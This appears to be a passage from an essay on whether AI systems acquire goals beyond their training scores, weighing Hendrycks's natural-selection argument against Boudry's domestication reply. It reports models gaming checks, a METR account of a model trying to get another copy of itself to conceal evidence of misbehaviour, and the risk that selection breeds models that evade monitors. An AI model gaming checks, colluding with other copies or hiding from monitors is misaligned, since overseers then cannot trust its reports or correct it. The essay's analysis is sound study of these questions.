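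That is encouraging for anyone who can find the loopholes. It would be less encouraging if a model had a lasting goal of its own, because the model might then look for a loophole that nobody had closed. But we don't need to suppose that any of these models had such a goal, since a general habit of satisfying checks would explain nearly everything they did. GPT-5.6 Sol is a more worrying case. METR mentions that incidents at OpenAI included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

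A better test for a learned goal would put that goal in conflict with the score. Suppose we suspect that a coding model has learned the goal of keeping its programs running. We could offer it a high score for deleting one of them. If it repeatedly gave up the score to save the program, and found new ways to save it when we blocked the old ones, we would have good evidence that it was pursuing something other than the proxy.

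### Whether it would pursue its makers' fitness

Someone might accept all this and still suspect that there is a deeper target behind the ratings. Natural selection shaped the people who built the system, so a sufficiently intelligent system might disregard both the proxy and their stated wishes, and instead pursue the reproductive success that explains why they have wishes.

None of the accounts of function implies that a health chatbot trained on patients' ratings has the goal of increasing its makers' fitness. If intentions fix its purpose, it is for giving health advice, unless somebody built it to increase births. On a selection theory, its function depends on the chatbot's own line of copies, or on what earned high ratings in training. Under Beer's maxim, any effect on births would be part of its purpose, but a system can have an effect without pursuing it, as a bus produces exhaust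 fumes without trying to. On Dennett's view, we should say that the chatbot has a goal if this helps us predict what it will do. If we assumed that its goal was its makers' fitness, we would expect strange advice that ignored the patients' own families and encouraged the company's engineers to have more children.

The best case for the suspicion is the view that artifacts serve their builders' genes. Suppose the chatbot is for spreading its makers' genes, as a dam is for spreading the beaver's. That would be a fact about where the chatbot came from, and the chatbot could have this purpose without pursuing it, just as the dam does.

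A capable system will know about natural selection, but knowing what would increase somebody's fitness gives the system no reason to increase that fitness. Many people understand natural selection and still use contraception. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, points out that intelligence by itself doesn't determine goals, and that two equally intelligent beings could want completely different things.

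Training on ratings would usually discourage a chatbot from promoting its users' genetic fitness. If a patient asks for reliable contraception and the chatbot talks her out of it so that she will pass on her genes, she will presumably give it a low rating. If a government built a system scored on the national birth rate, that system might pursue births aggressively. But it would do so because its makers chose that score, not because it had discovered that their purpose was to reproduce.

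Evolution does have an indirect influence on what such a system pursues. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy mention that people need oxygen and that the Earth has it because people evolved here, not because anyone chose the level. A system that learned our preferences well would protect the air, which would help people survive and have children. It would also help them get the contraceptive pill, because it was trained on what people want, even when that doesn't spread their genes.

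### Selection among AI systems

The claim about competition also involves fitness, but it is the fitness of the AI systems' own lines of copies. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the case in a 2023 paper called *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans*. According to Boudry, the argument goes like this:

1. Natural selection can act on anything with inherited differences that affect survival or copying, including things that aren't alive.
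2. AI systems already have such differences. New versions inherit much from old ones, and companies keep developing the successful ones.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish and deceptive creatures.
4. Companies and governments that compete will hand over more decisions to the most effective systems, which will tend to be deceptive and to seek power.

The first two steps don't require any system to want to spread. Suppose a company sells two versions of a chatbot, both trained on the same ratings and neither with any goal beyond its next answer, but one flatters its users more. Demand increases the number of copies of the plain version by 20% a year and of the flattering version by 50%. If the flattering version starts with 10% of all copies, it has about 25% after five years and 51% after ten.

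In a paper that *The Selfish Machine* summarises, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept the first two steps but reject the third as it applies to AI. They argue that selection produces selfishness when it is blind. Selection shapes dogs too, but breeders mostly choose the friendly ones, and a dog that attacks people is unlikely to have puppies. Boudry counts an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release.

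He also denies that ruthless competition between companies makes their products ruthless. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want to arrive alive. Even hostile governments don't want weapons that turn on the people who built them.

The comparison with dogs is a good answer to the claim that selection as such breeds selfishness, but a weaker reason to expect systems that people would be happy with. The egg farmer had complete control over which hens bred and still got aggressive ones. Breeders can select only for what they notice, and a plane crash is easier to notice than a chatbot's flattery. If buyers like being flattered, their preferences spread the trait.

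Deception is particularly hard to remove by selection. If a developer drops every version that its monitors catch misbehaving, the surviving versions may be well behaved or may be good at avoiding the monitors. METR worries about this in future models. It regards the rather obvious misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems, and says it could become more concerned if later models seemed much better behaved.

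Boudry concedes that domestication can be superficial, since dogs still bite and cattle still resist slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. (This may apply less to AI systems, which have no wild ancestors.) He also agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could become very dangerous if people let them compete in an environment where the most ruthless survived and copied themselves.

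So the disagreement is largely about how long people will control which systems get copied, and whether they will use that control well. Boudry calls house cats only partly domesticated, because most of them roam freely and choose their own mates. An AI company could gradually end up with similarly partial control by letting its systems do more of the designing, testing and choosing of their successors. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies in that direction. The safety record of airlines offers little reassurance here, because aeroplanes play no part in choosing their successors.
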